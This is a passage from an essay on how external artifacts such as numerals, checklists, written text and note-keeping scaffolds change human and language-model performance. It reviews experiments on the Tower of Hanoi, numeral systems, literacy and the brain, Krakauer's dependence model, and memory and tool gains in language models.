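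In two related experiments, with 24 students each, the researchers varied the number of rules. When students had to remember every rule, Zhang reports that they took 8.8 seconds per necessary move with two rules, 21.5 with three and 18.5 with four. When the objects enforced all but one of the rules, the times were 6.9, 9.0 and 12.5 seconds, and nobody made an error. A fourth rule to remember didn't slow students down further, but each extra rule also removes some of the legal moves. Zhang and Norman think that students whose memory was already full did little planning and mostly made whatever moves the rules allowed.

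Moving information out of the head doesn't always help. In another experiment, 36 students solved versions of the puzzle in which an object's rank depended on its size, its position or its colour. Size and position show the order directly, but students had to memorise that red outranks green and green outranks yellow. They were fastest with position, but not significantly slower with colour than with size. Three colours in order are easy to remember, so displaying the order helped little, and how quickly people could take in the display mattered more.

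Everyone finished the puzzle in the main experiment, even with the oranges. The experiment therefore shows that an artifact can make a solvable problem much easier, but not that it can help people solve a problem they otherwise couldn't.

### Two calculations in Arabic and Roman numerals

Zhang and Norman's opening example of the same effect is that 73 × 27 is easier to calculate than LXXIII × XXVII. Most readers will agree, but most also spent years at school practising with Arabic numerals and have never multiplied Roman ones. To separate the effect of the notation from the effect of practice, Dirk Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth worked out pen-and-paper procedures for both systems in 2008 and used computer models to count the steps, such as reading a symbol, recalling a fact or writing something down. They used the older Roman system, in which 4 is written IIII rather than IV, so the value of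 a numeral is the sum of its symbols.

To add 3920 and 112 in Arabic numerals, we work from right to left. First, 0 and 2 make 2, and 2 and 1 make 3. Then 9 and 1 make 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. Finally, 3 and the carried 1 make 4, giving 4032. Each step uses an addition fact that we had to memorise.

In Roman numerals, the numbers are MMMDCCCCXX and CXII. We write all their symbols together in order of value:

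MMM D CCCCC XXX II

Five Cs make a D, which gives us two Ds, and two Ds make an M, so the answer is MMMMXXXII. We needed only rules for exchanging symbols, not addition facts. This method is much like pushing counters together on a counting board.

The product 56 × 72 is also 4032. In Arabic numerals, we first multiply 56 by 2. Twice 6 is 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. Twice 5 is 10, and the carried 1 makes 11, which gives 112. Then we multiply 56 by 7. Seven times 6 is 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. Seven times 5 is 35, and the carried 4 makes 39, which gives 392. Because the 7 stands for 70, we write this one column to the left, as 3920. Finally, we add 112 and 3920, as we have just done.

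In Roman numerals, the problem is LVI × LXXII. We multiply every symbol in one number by every symbol in the other:

| × | L | V | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | MMD | CCL | L |
| **X** | D | L | X |
| **X** | D | L | X |
| **I** | L | V | I |
| **I** | L | V | I |

Together, the products are MM DDD CC LLLLLL XX VV II. Two Vs make an X, and six Ls make three Cs. There are now five Cs, which make a D, and the four Ds make two Ms. The answer is again MMMMXXXII.

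The Roman method took 15 multiplications instead of four, and 19 symbols of intermediate results instead of seven. But it uses a smaller multiplication table, because the seven Roman symbols have 7 × 7 = 49 products, while the ten digits have 10 × 10 = 100. (If we count 5 × 7 and 7 × 5 as one fact, the totals are 28 and 55.) It also required no carrying in the head. The Roman system is awkward for large numbers, since M × M is a million, and writing a million with the seven letters takes a thousand Ms.

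The models showed the same pattern. According to *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*, by De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm, the Roman procedures involved more reading, writing and shifting of attention, but put little strain on working memory. The Arabic procedures minimized writing and required more mental work. Schlimm and Neth concluded that the Roman procedures were no harder for people to carry out. That conclusion depends on how one weighs the effort of recalling a fact against that of making a few more pen strokes, which counting steps can't determine. Schlimm and Neth had to devise the Roman procedures themselves, because there is hardly any evidence of how the Romans did arithmetic.

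Zhang and Norman favour Arabic numerals. In the 1993 conference paper *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* and a longer 1995 article, they treat a number system much like the Tower of Hanoi, as information divided between the user's mind and the page. They analyse which constraints the notation enforces and which the user has to keep in mind. De Cruz and colleagues call this work more theoretical than empirical, and the same is largely true of Schlimm and Neth's models. Neither pair had watched people calculate in two notations they knew equally well.

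### What newcomers find easier

In *The role of number notation*, Attila Krajcsi and Eszter Szabó (2012) tested people with two notations they had invented, one sign-value and one place-value. Both used unfamiliar symbols and counted in fours instead of tens. In a sign-value notation, such as Roman numerals, the writer repeats a symbol as often as necessary, and it has the same value wherever it stands, unlike a digit in a place-value notation. The number 27 is one sixteen, two fours and three ones, so it takes six symbols in their sign-value notation and three in their place-value notation.

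Hungarian students learned both notations and then picked the larger of two numbers. They were faster and made fewer mistakes with the sign-value notation. In a second experiment, other students judged whether the proposed answer to an addition was correct. They were again faster with the sign-value notation, but there was no significant difference in errors.

These experiments may overstate the advantage of the sign-value notation. In the first, Krajcsi and Szabó excluded six of the 30 students for using a wrong method. Five of them had counted the symbols in the sign-value notation instead of adding up their values. Beginners might easily make that mistake, so excluding these students probably makes the notation look easier than it is. In the addition experiment, students improved more with practice in the place-value notation, so the gap narrowed. They also only judged finished answers,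 so they never had to write out the longer sign-value numerals.

Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Learning Number Notations*, ran a larger test in which nobody explained the rules. They randomly assigned 204 adults to one of two invented notations, this time counting in threes. Participants watched the first 12 numerals appear in order 60 times, with each numeral shown for half a second. They then had to say which of two numerals was larger. Some questions used the numerals for the next 12 numbers, which they had never seen.

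| Notation | Correct on numerals they had seen | Correct on new numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-value | 89% | 85% |
| Place-value | 81% | 76% |

People evidently picked up the structure of both systems, because a further group that watched numerals in a meaningless order got only 53 percent right. The task involved no calculation, and it should have been easier for the place-value group, because a longer place-value numeral is always the larger one. The sign-value group still did better. On the numerals they had seen, though, the sign-value group took about a tenth of a second longer to answer, so some of its extra accuracy may have come from taking more care.

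The participants in both studies also already knew about numbers. *The cognitive processing of numerical bases* (Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller, 2025) reviews evidence that people carry over what they know about one kind of number to another, even when it misleads them. For example, many children think that 1/56 is larger than 1/6, because 56 is larger than 6. Adults who have used Arabic numerals all their lives might therefore find a new place-value system easier, or might keep confusing it with the old one.

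A better comparison would be between two notations that the same person has practised equally, but De Cruz and colleagues say researchers have rarely made one. They mention the historian Paul Tannery, who taught himself to calculate with Greek alphabetic numerals in the nineteenth century. These use 27 letters for the units, tens and hundreds, so 208 is written ση. Tannery reported that his calculations took little longer than with modern numerals. He was one enthusiastic person and gave few details, but his report suggests that much of the apparent clumsiness of old numerals comes from our lack of practice.

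Which notation is better also depends on the task. We can see at once that the numeral 9 is odd, but with nine tally strokes we have to count. Tallies are easier to add, though, because we only have to put the strokes together.

A notation moves work between the head and the page. Roman numerals put more of it on the page, as longer numerals and more steps. Arabic numerals save ink and paper, but people first have to memorise the tables and learn to carry. That is worthwhile for a society that sends its children to school for years. It was less obviously worthwhile for a medieval merchant with a counting board, which may be partly why Europeans took so long to switch.

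Mental arithmetic still depends partly on the structure of the notation. Neth found that people add 16 + 4 faster than 16 + 3, even though 4 is larger, because 20 is a round number in base ten. People who learn to calculate on an imagined abacus are a more striking example. Machines also have to handle the notation. Charles Babbage wrote that the most important part of his Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed in the nineteenth century, was its method of carrying the tens.

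### Chimpanzees, sweets and numerals

A symbol can also help because of what it leaves out. The psychologist Sarah Boysen offered chimpanzees a choice between two amounts of sweets, such as one and four. Each chimpanzee received the amount it had not pointed at, so it should have pointed at the smaller one, but the chimpanzees kept pointing at the larger one. They don't seem to overcome this easily with practice, since Vlamings et al. (2006) describe chimpanzees that still chose the larger amount after 400 trials. Three-year-old children also have trouble with tasks like this.

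Boysen's chimpanzees had already learned some Arabic numerals. In *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees*, Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996) replaced the sweets with cards showing numerals. All the animals immediately began to favour the smaller numeral, which earned them the larger reward. When the sweets came back, the animals stopped favouring the smaller amount, even though they knew it was the right choice. Boysen and colleagues conclude that seeing the sweets triggers an urge to reach for more, and that a numeral conveys the amount without triggering that urge.

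Getting that far took a good deal of training. Boysen had earlier taught a chimpanzee, Sheba, to match pieces of food to cards with the same number of markers, and had then replaced the markers with numerals. Learning the order of the numerals was a separate task. In *Processing of Ordinality and Transitivity by Chimpanzees* (1993), Boysen, Berntson and colleagues first trained three chimpanzees on pairs of boxes from a series, A to E, always rewarding the later box in the pair. When they first offered B and D together, all three animals chose D. With the numerals 1 to 5, only one of the three reliably chose 4 over 2. The other two showed no preference, and the researchers gave further training before testing again. The successful animal also learned to choose 2 over 4 when the researchers reversed the task, although chimpanzees had found it hard to choose the smaller amount with sweets.

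In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, people were only quicker with the better artifact. Here the same animals failed with one kind of object and succeeded with another, which is good evidence that an artifact can turn failure into success. But only a handful of animals took part, and apes can also solve the problem without numerals. Uher and Call, in *How the great apes perform on the reversed reward contingency task II*, tested 15 chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas. Some had already learned to choose the smaller of two amounts of real food, and they went on to do so with amounts they hadn't practised on. The numerals also helped only because training had changed the animals by teaching them what the numerals meant.

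### Surgical checklists

A surgical checklist contains steps that the team already knows how to do but may forget. In 2009, Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published a study of a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Teams paused before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. At each pause, someone read out items such as the patient's identity, antibiotics and the sponge count, and the team confirmed them.

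The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. These are very large effects for a checklist. But the study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes may have contributed, and staff may take more care when they know researchers are watching. The researchers also tracked six basic safety measures. Even with the checklist, teams carried out all six in only 57 percent of operations, up from 34 percent.

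The Canadian province of Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to use surgical checklists. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, and neither change was statistically significant. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The checklists may therefore have prevented up to about a fifth of deaths, or none, but the result is hard to reconcile with a drop of nearly half.

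Ontario had less room for improvement, since its death rate was already below the rate the eight hospitals reached with the checklist. In a commentary on the study, the surgeon and patient safety researcher Lucian Leape offered another explanation, that many teams probably weren't really using the checklist. The evidence that they used it in nearly all operations came from the hospitals themselves.

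A randomised trial in Norway, reported by Arvid Haugen and colleagues in 2015, supports the view that checklists can work. They chose at random the order in which five surgical specialties at two hospitals began using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths across the two hospitals also fell, but the change was not statistically significant. The staff knew when they were using the checklist, but the random order makes it much less likely that some other change explains the result.

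A hospital can adopt a surgical checklist without changing what happens in the operating room. The full coffee cups in Zhang and Norman's puzzle constrained every player, including those who never thought about the rules, but a checklist helps only if the surgical team stops, listens to each item and checks it, and if a junior nurse feels able to tell a senior surgeon that the answer is no. A busy nurse can tick "antibiotics given" at the end of the operation without having asked anyone. The completed form looks the same whether or not the team did the checks, so a hospital that counts its forms can report almost perfect use even if nobody reads the checklist.

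## What changes inside the user: brain scans, ancient DNA and taking the tool away

The experiments with puzzles and invented numerals were short, so their users had little time to change. Learning to read well takes years. If those years alter the brain, a reader's ability depends on both the altered brain and the page, and the claim that the brain stayed the same can be true only of the genes.

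### Reading and the visual cortex

For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten were illiterate, 31 had learned to read at school as children, and 22 had never been to school but had learned to read as adults. Most earlier brain studies had compared schooled people with unschooled people, so, like Luria's work, they couldn't separate the effects of reading from those of school. This study could, because the 22 late learners had learned to read without going to school.

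People lay in a brain scanner and looked at written sentences, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, or listened to speech. The better they could read, the more strongly strings of letters activated the visual word form area, a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back. Reading skill accounted for almost half of the variation in this response between people. The response also rose with reading skill among those who had never been to school.

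Some of the changes appeared in how the brain responded to things other than text. In better readers, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes responded more strongly to horizontal checkerboards but not to vertical ones, presumably because lines of Portuguese run horizontally. A region that processes the sounds of speech responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in readers as in illiterate people. Ong was therefore right that literacy affects people even when they are only listening, although a stronger response to speech isn't a different way of reasoning.

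Nearly all of these differences also appeared in the late learners, so adult brains can still change in this way. But Dehaene and colleagues compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned, so the adults who learned to read may already have differed from those who didn't.

The same doubt applies to a 2009 study by Manuel Carreiras and colleagues. They compared the brain structure of former guerrillas in Colombia who learned to read as adults with that of carefully matched adults who couldn't read. Huettig and Mishra (2014), in *How Literacy Acquisition Affects the Illiterate Mind*, describe the illiterate group as 22 people with an average age of about 33, either former guerrillas or housewives from similar backgrounds. The late readers had more grey matter in several regions that reading uses, and more white matter, the brain's wiring, in part of the bundle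 that connects its two halves.

Huettig and Mishra doubt that anyone can fully separate literacy from schooling, since even informal reading lessons resemble school in some ways. Which of the two is responsible hardly matters for the claim that brains stayed the same, because the brain changed within one lifetime either way.

### Whether words crowd out faces

Dehaene and Laurent Cohen argue that the brain can't have evolved a mechanism for reading, because writing is too recent and, until the last century, too few people used it for it to affect the human genome. Learners must therefore put existing circuits to a new use, which Dehaene and Cohen call neuronal recycling. *A cultural side effect* quotes their description of a suitable circuit as one that already does something close to the new task and is flexible enough to change.

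The visual word form area receives detailed information from the centre of gaze, where readers need it. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) adds that the area is connected to language areas before children learn to read, which may explain why it ends up in much the same place in everyone. Blind people also activate it when they read braille by touch, so it can't depend on the shapes of printed letters alone.

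If reading takes over old circuits, their old functions might suffer. Dehaene and colleagues found some evidence of this in the word area, which responded less to faces in readers than in illiterate people from similar backgrounds. The effect was modest and appeared mainly in people who had learned to read as children. The places that responded most strongly to faces were unaffected.

Most later studies have not found a loss. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned people in India who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. Responses to faces and other images covered no less of the cortex in readers than in people who could not read. *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019), the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' article on the same study, reports that the team scanned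 over ninety adults and concluded that the word area overlaps neighbouring areas instead of replacing them.

In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) followed ten six-year-olds through their first year at school and scanned each of them six or seven times. The areas of cortex that came to respond to words had earlier shown a weak preference for tools, which they kept. Dehaene and his co-authors therefore revised the recycling hypothesis. They now think words occupy cortex that has not yet specialised much, without displacing established responses.

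All the studies above are observational. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) instead reports a randomised trial with five-year-olds. Half the children spent 30 hours over two weeks learning letters and their sounds, while the others practised spoken language. The two courses had different effects on how the children's visual cortex responded to words compared with cars. Much of the difference came from a weaker response to words in the spoken-language group, which nobody had predicted. Children whose response to words grew did not show a weaker response to faces or cars. *Assessing white matter plasticity in a randomized controlled trial*, which appears to cover the same trial, found no measurable change in the brain's main white-matter connections. The trial shows that lessons alter brain activity quickly, but two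 weeks is a small part of learning to read, so it can't confirm that reading causes the larger differences between adults.

Learning to read may still have a small drawback. Readers have to learn that b and d are different letters, even though an object such as a tool is the same object when mirrored. *A cultural side effect* reports that readers are worse than illiterate people at ignoring mirror reversal when they judge whether two pictures show the same familiar object. On the other hand, *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces* links literacy to better processing of the relations between the parts of a face. Whatever the balance of gains and losses, learning to read changes the brain.

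### Ten thousand years of selection

Children don't inherit these changes from parents who read, and have to learn for themselves. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive genetic evidence on whether the inherited brain has changed too. It analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people.

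A gene variant may become more common because it helps people survive and have children, or because of chance or migration. Akbari and colleagues therefore looked for variants whose frequency had moved in the same direction across times and places, more than the relationships between populations could explain. They concluded that selection had acted strongly on many hundreds of variants in the past 10,000 years. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* reports that hundreds of genes were affected. More than half have known links to disease or other traits today, but it isn't clear what made each one useful in prehistory.

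Geneticists can also add up the small effects of many variants into a score that partly predicts a trait in living people. Some of these scores shifted by about one standard deviation, as measured among people today. The scores for body fat and schizophrenia fell, and those for cognitive test performance rose. Norman's remark that people have not evolved significantly in recorded history is therefore too strong for genes in general.

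It is much less clear that ancient people's mental abilities changed. Akbari and colleagues caution that these variants' effects were estimated in industrialised societies. A variant that goes with high test scores today might do so because it makes children more willing to sit still in class, or because it is more common in families that can afford good schools. Neither would have mattered in the same way for a Bronze Age farmer, and we cannot test the abilities of people who lived then. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) criticises writers who cite scores based on such variants in support of "race science", and argues that by the standards of the geneticists who developed the scores, the evidence points the other way. The study by Akbari and colleagues also covers only one part of the world, while people everywhere have learned to read and do science.

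Even if we take the score at face value, it moved far too slowly to explain the spread of literacy. Suppose it rose steadily by one standard deviation in 10,000 years, and a generation lasts 28 years. Then the rise per generation was

$$\frac{28}{10{,}000} \approx 0.003 \text{ standard deviations}.$$

Huettig and Mishra report that about 60 percent of people in France were illiterate in 1740 and less than 10 percent in 1880. Over those five generations, the score would have risen by about 0.014 standard deviations, too little for any test to detect.

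At the same rate, the score would have changed by half a standard deviation over the five thousand years since the first tablets, which is not negligible. But even today the score predicts only part of the differences in test results, so any change in ability would probably have been smaller. Genetic change may have contributed over that whole period, but it can't account for the fast changes.

### Taking the tool away

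Brain scans can show that learning to use a tool has changed someone, but not what that person can do without it. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer distinguishes complementary tools, which leave people more able even after the tool is taken away, from competitive tools, which people depend on more as they use them and which leave them less able on their own. His standard examples are the map, which helps people learn their way around, and satellite navigation, which gives them turn-by-turn directions.

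The abacus can be highly complementary. On a Japanese abacus, each column has one bead worth five and four beads worth one each. Children first learn to calculate by moving the beads, then practise with imagined beads, a method called mental abacus. In 2016, David Barner and colleagues published a three-year trial of the method with 204 children in India who were between five and seven at the start. The researchers randomly assigned them to mental abacus lessons or to extra lessons in ordinary mathematics.

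The mental abacus group became better at arithmetic, even without an abacus in front of them. Their working memory and other basic abilities didn't improve more than the other children's, and the children who gained most had begun with good spatial memory. As with the Vai readers, practice improved a specific skill rather than general mental ability. The skill also took time to develop. Krakauer cites a one-year classroom trial in which mental abacus had no advantage over other methods.

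Students who learn with a chatbot may keep much less. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with almost a thousand high school students in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam without aids. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had a chat program based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third group had a version that used teachers' advice to give hints instead of answers.

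The ordinary chat program raised students' practice scores by 48 percent, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127 percent. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary program scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

The exam covered what these students had just been practising, so they hadn't lost an old skill. Those who used the ordinary program had probably learned less in the first place because they let it do the work. A much longer study would be needed to find out whether a tool can erode what someone already knows. Still, the results show that students' performance with a tool can be a misleading measure of both the learner and the tool.

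### Krakauer's model of dependence

Krakauer has built a mathematical model of how such outcomes might develop over time. It follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Competence, $c$, is how well someone would do the task if the tool were taken away. Reliance, $x$, is the share of the steps they hand over to the tool. In slightly simplified notation, their rates of change are

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = r(1-x)(\tau-c) - \mu x c,$$

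$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta a\,\sigma(c^*-c)(1-x) - \big(\alpha(1-a)+\epsilon\big)x.$$

In the equation for competence, people gain it from the steps they do themselves, and the gain slows as they near a ceiling, $\tau$. They lose competence through the steps they hand over, and the more competent they are, the faster they lose it.

In the equation for reliance, $a$ is the tool's availability, from 0 to 1. Reliance grows when the tool is available and competence has dropped below a threshold, $c^*$, which Krakauer sets at 0.5. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from near 0 when competence is well above the threshold to near 1 when it is well below. Reliance falls when the tool is often unavailable, and people also give up the tool at a low constant rate. The remaining parameters set the speed of each process.

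The equations form a feedback loop. Someone whose competence slips uses the tool more, gets less practice, and slips further, while someone who is competent has little reason to use the tool and stays in practice. With Krakauer's values and an availability of 0.6, there are two stable outcomes. A person either hands over about 1 percent of the steps and keeps a competence of 0.99, or hands over about 78 percent and has a competence of 0.19. Two people with equal access to the same tool can therefore end up with different outcomes because one of them learned the task before getting the tool.

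When a tool's availability exceeds about 0.87, the competent state no longer exists, and even well-trained people become dependent. They regain competence only if availability drops below about 0.38, where the dependent state disappears. Beginners become dependent as soon as availability exceeds that lower threshold. Because training lets people withstand greater availability, Krakauer recommends teaching arithmetic before handing out calculators, and programming before coding agents.

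The exact numbers mean little outside the model because they depend on parameter values that Krakauer chose rather than on measurements of people. Nobody knows what 38 percent of maximum availability would be for a phone that is always in someone's pocket.

#### Transparency

The ceiling $\tau$ is what Krakauer calls the tool's transparency, the share of its workings that a user can reconstruct in their own head. He estimates it at 0.93 for a map and 0.25 for satellite navigation. The two thresholds above apply to a fully transparent tool. If transparency falls below a critical value, the competent state disappears however skilled the user was before, because the ceiling is then too low to keep people above the point where they start to rely on the tool.

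That conclusion depends heavily on how Krakauer sets up the model. The ceiling applies to everything a person does, including the steps they do themselves. A driver who has satellite navigation but ignores it and works out every turn would still fall towards a competence of 0.25. In his simulations of opaque tools, nobody can start with more competence than the tool's transparency allows. Much of what the model seems to show about experts is therefore built into its assumptions. Krakauer also says that people who mastered arithmetic before using calculators can keep the skill. This matches experience but is hard to reconcile with the model, because a pocket calculator hides its working as thoroughly as satellite navigation does.

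According to Krakauer, a user who reconstructs and checks a language model's output can learn a method from it, while a user who simply accepts it becomes less able. The trial in Turkey partly supports this. The version of the AI that gave hints avoided the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students without AI, so making people do more of the work didn't produce a lasting gain.

#### How much of the model has evidence behind it

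Krakauer grades the evidence for each part of the model and finds good support for the idea that unused skills fade. An analysis that pooled 53 studies found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. His fit to those results suggests that cognitive skills decay about twice as fast as physical ones. Among airline pilots, skill at flying by hand depended more on recent practice than on total experience, which is also consistent with the model.

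He says that three parts have only correlational support:

- the existence of two stable states
- the claim that one person can become more capable with a tool while becoming less competent without it
- a "capacity wall", a size of task beyond which a partly learned mental version of the tool leaves people worse off than before they had the tool

The two stable states are central to the model, so this is a serious gap. Krakauer proposes an experiment to fill it. Researchers would make a tool more and more available to the same people, then gradually withdraw it. If he is right, competence should return only after availability has fallen well below the level at which competence collapsed.

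Some of his other grades are generous. He rates the evidence that satellite navigation erodes spatial memory as strong, but the 2020 study he cites, by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot, retested only 13 drivers after three years. Those who had used satellite navigation more showed a steeper decline in spatial memory, and they hadn't reported a poorer sense of direction at the start.

### The reader and the page

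It is tempting to use withdrawal tests to divide human progress into a part that people learned and a part that stays on the page. For reading, this doesn't work. Write $P(b,t)$ for what someone with brain $b$ can do with text $t$, and let $b_0$ be a brain before its owner learns to read, $b_1$ the same brain afterwards, and $0$ the absence of any text. A textbook in a language one can speak but not read is no help, so

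$$P(b_0,t) = P(b_0,0).$$

But a reader can do far more with the textbook than without it, so $P(b_1,t)$ is much larger than $P(b_1,0)$. The book seems to account for almost the whole gain if we take it away from a reader, but for none of it if we give it to someone who can't read. The gain needs both the book and the changed brain, and there is no correct way to divide it between them.

In Overmann and Wynn's account of cuneiform, writing altered its users' brains over the centuries, and the users then altered the writing.

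Human history is weaker evidence for what a model with fixed weights can gain from notes and tools, because the people changed along with their tools. Their genes changed little in the relevant time, but they had to learn each new notation before using it, and they often learned to do part of the work in their heads. A model with fixed weights has already done its learning, so its closest human parallel is an educated adult who picks up a new artifact and has little time to learn from it, like the students who solved Zhang and Norman's puzzle using cups of coffee.

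## Experiments on language models with fixed weights

A student who has just solved a puzzle with oranges still remembers some of it when the coffee cups arrive. Zhang and Norman could only vary the order of the versions and hope that such effects cancelled out. Someone who reads for twenty years changes far more, and nobody can put them back as they were. With a language model, researchers can give one copy an artifact, withhold it from another, and start both copies with the same weights and no memory of earlier runs. If $s_1$ is a scaffold that includes the artifact and $s_0$ is the same scaffold without it, the gain is

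$$P(w,s_1) - P(w,s_0),$$

and $w$ is the same in both terms.

Zhou and colleagues compare AI agents with the history of writing and printing, and sort a model's artifacts into three kinds. Memory is stored notes that carry work over from one session to the next. Skills are written procedures; without them, a model works out the same job afresh each time and may do it differently. Protocols are fixed formats for dealing with tools and other programs, and they replace free-form requests, which easily go wrong. Zhou and colleagues say that many of the largest gains in reliability came from changes outside the model. But their paper is a review, and the parallel with human history is their interpretation, so the evidence has to come from experiments by others.

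### Gains measured in training compute

An early attempt to put a size on such gains was *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute $C$ gets a better score once someone adds a tool or a technique. If a plain model would need compute $C'$ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is

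$$\frac{C'}{C}.$$

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, could use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions was equivalent to training with at least 20 times the compute. Most of the techniques they studied had gains equivalent to more than 5 times the compute, and some to more than 20 times. Applying a technique typically had a one-time cost of less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

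That one-time cost paid for extra training, which means that many of these techniques changed the weights. Toolformer's developers, for instance, trained it to use its tools. The techniques that left the weights alone had no one-time compute cost, but each answer became more expensive:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
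| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | About 10 times higher |
| An agent that plans, keeps notes and retries | More than 10 on one programming test | About 80 times higher |

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 10 on one test is also less useful than ten times more training, which usually improves a model at many things. The models are old too, and developers now train models to reason in writing before they answer, so telling a model to think step by step adds much less than it did in 2023.

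### Notes that a model keeps for itself

For *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had models keep notes while they worked through a series of problems. When the model gets problem $x_i$, it reads its current notes, $M_i$, and writes an answer, $y_i$. The same model then follows a different set of instructions to revise the notes:

$$y_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, y_i).$$

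Only the notes change from one problem to the next. The model gets no feedback on whether its answers are right, so it has to judge what is worth keeping. In a second version, the model also looks up its answers to the three most similar earlier problems and revises its notes before it answers.

The paper's headline figures compare the notes with a plain prompt. That comparison is too generous, because the prompt for the note-keeping model also contained advice on solving problems and on writing and running Python programs. The fair comparison is with a model that got the same advice and an empty page of notes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the second version of the notes:

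| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain prompt | Advice, no notes | Advice and notes | GPT-4o, plain prompt | Advice, no notes | Advice and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 2024 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Competition mathematics, 2020–24 | 6.7 | 30.1 | 40.6 | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 59.6 | 60.1 | 68.7 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
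| Filling in the signs of an equation | 44.8 | 56.4 | 97.8 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 99.2 |
| Game of 24 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |

Claude's score on the 2020–24 mathematics problems rose sixfold, but about two thirds of the increase came from the advice. On the 2024 competition, which has only 30 questions, the notes added three correct answers for Claude and one for GPT-4o.

The largest gain was on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers arithmetically to make 24. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 12 can be combined as 12 ÷ (3 − 5 ÷ 2). Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote a short program that tried every combination, saved it in its notes, and reused it for the later puzzles. Claude had the same advice about Python but kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and its notes hardly helped. The computer did the searching for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had to come up with the program and identify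 it as worth saving.

Keeping notes uses more tokens than answering directly. On the 2024 competition, Claude used an average of 370 tokens per problem with the plain prompt, 494 with the advice alone and 1,035 with these notes. The simpler version of the notes took 1,831 tokens and scored 50.0 percent. Three attempts with the plain prompt would use about 1,100 tokens, and taking the majority answer from three attempts left Claude's score at 23.3 percent. The notes therefore helped in a way that using about as many tokens on repeated attempts did not.

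#### Notes that made things worse

A model can do worse with a full record of earlier work than with no notes at all. Suzgun and colleagues also pasted all the earlier problems and answers, unedited, into the prompt. On the 2024 competition, GPT-4o got 4 of the 30 questions right this way, compared with 11 when it had the same advice and no notes. Claude's score fell from 11 to 8. On the 2025 competition, GPT-4o fell from 3 to 1 and Claude from 7 to 2. These numbers are small, but the score fell in all four comparisons. Suzgun and colleagues think the mass of old material buried the useful parts.

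Bad notes can also spread mistakes, because the model applies a faulty saved method to every similar problem. Models sometimes lost their notes, too. They had to rewrite the whole page after each problem, and the new page replaced the old one, but sometimes they wrote only a remark that the previous content was preserved.

Smaller models gained less. GPT-4o-mini scored 16.7 percent on the 2024 competition with a plain prompt and 13.3 percent with notes, a difference of one question. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that a model that rarely finds the right answer fills its notes with failed attempts. But smaller models had mixed results even with notes written by a larger model, so poor notes don't fully explain the smaller gains.

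DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1, both trained for long reasoning, also showed little or no consistent improvement. Suzgun and colleagues again blame a limited ability to produce good solutions, as well as answers too long-winded to make good notes. The first explanation is odd, since both models were better at mathematics than GPT-4o. They may instead have been working out in their chains of thought what the notes would have supplied.

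### The same sum with commas

Experimenters can also give a model the same problem in a different notation. In 2024, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse tested whether commas help OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add long numbers. These models split digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left, so 4512678 becomes 451, 267 and 8, and 935421 becomes 935 and 421. The last groups, 8 and 421, don't line up, so the model can't add the numbers group by group.

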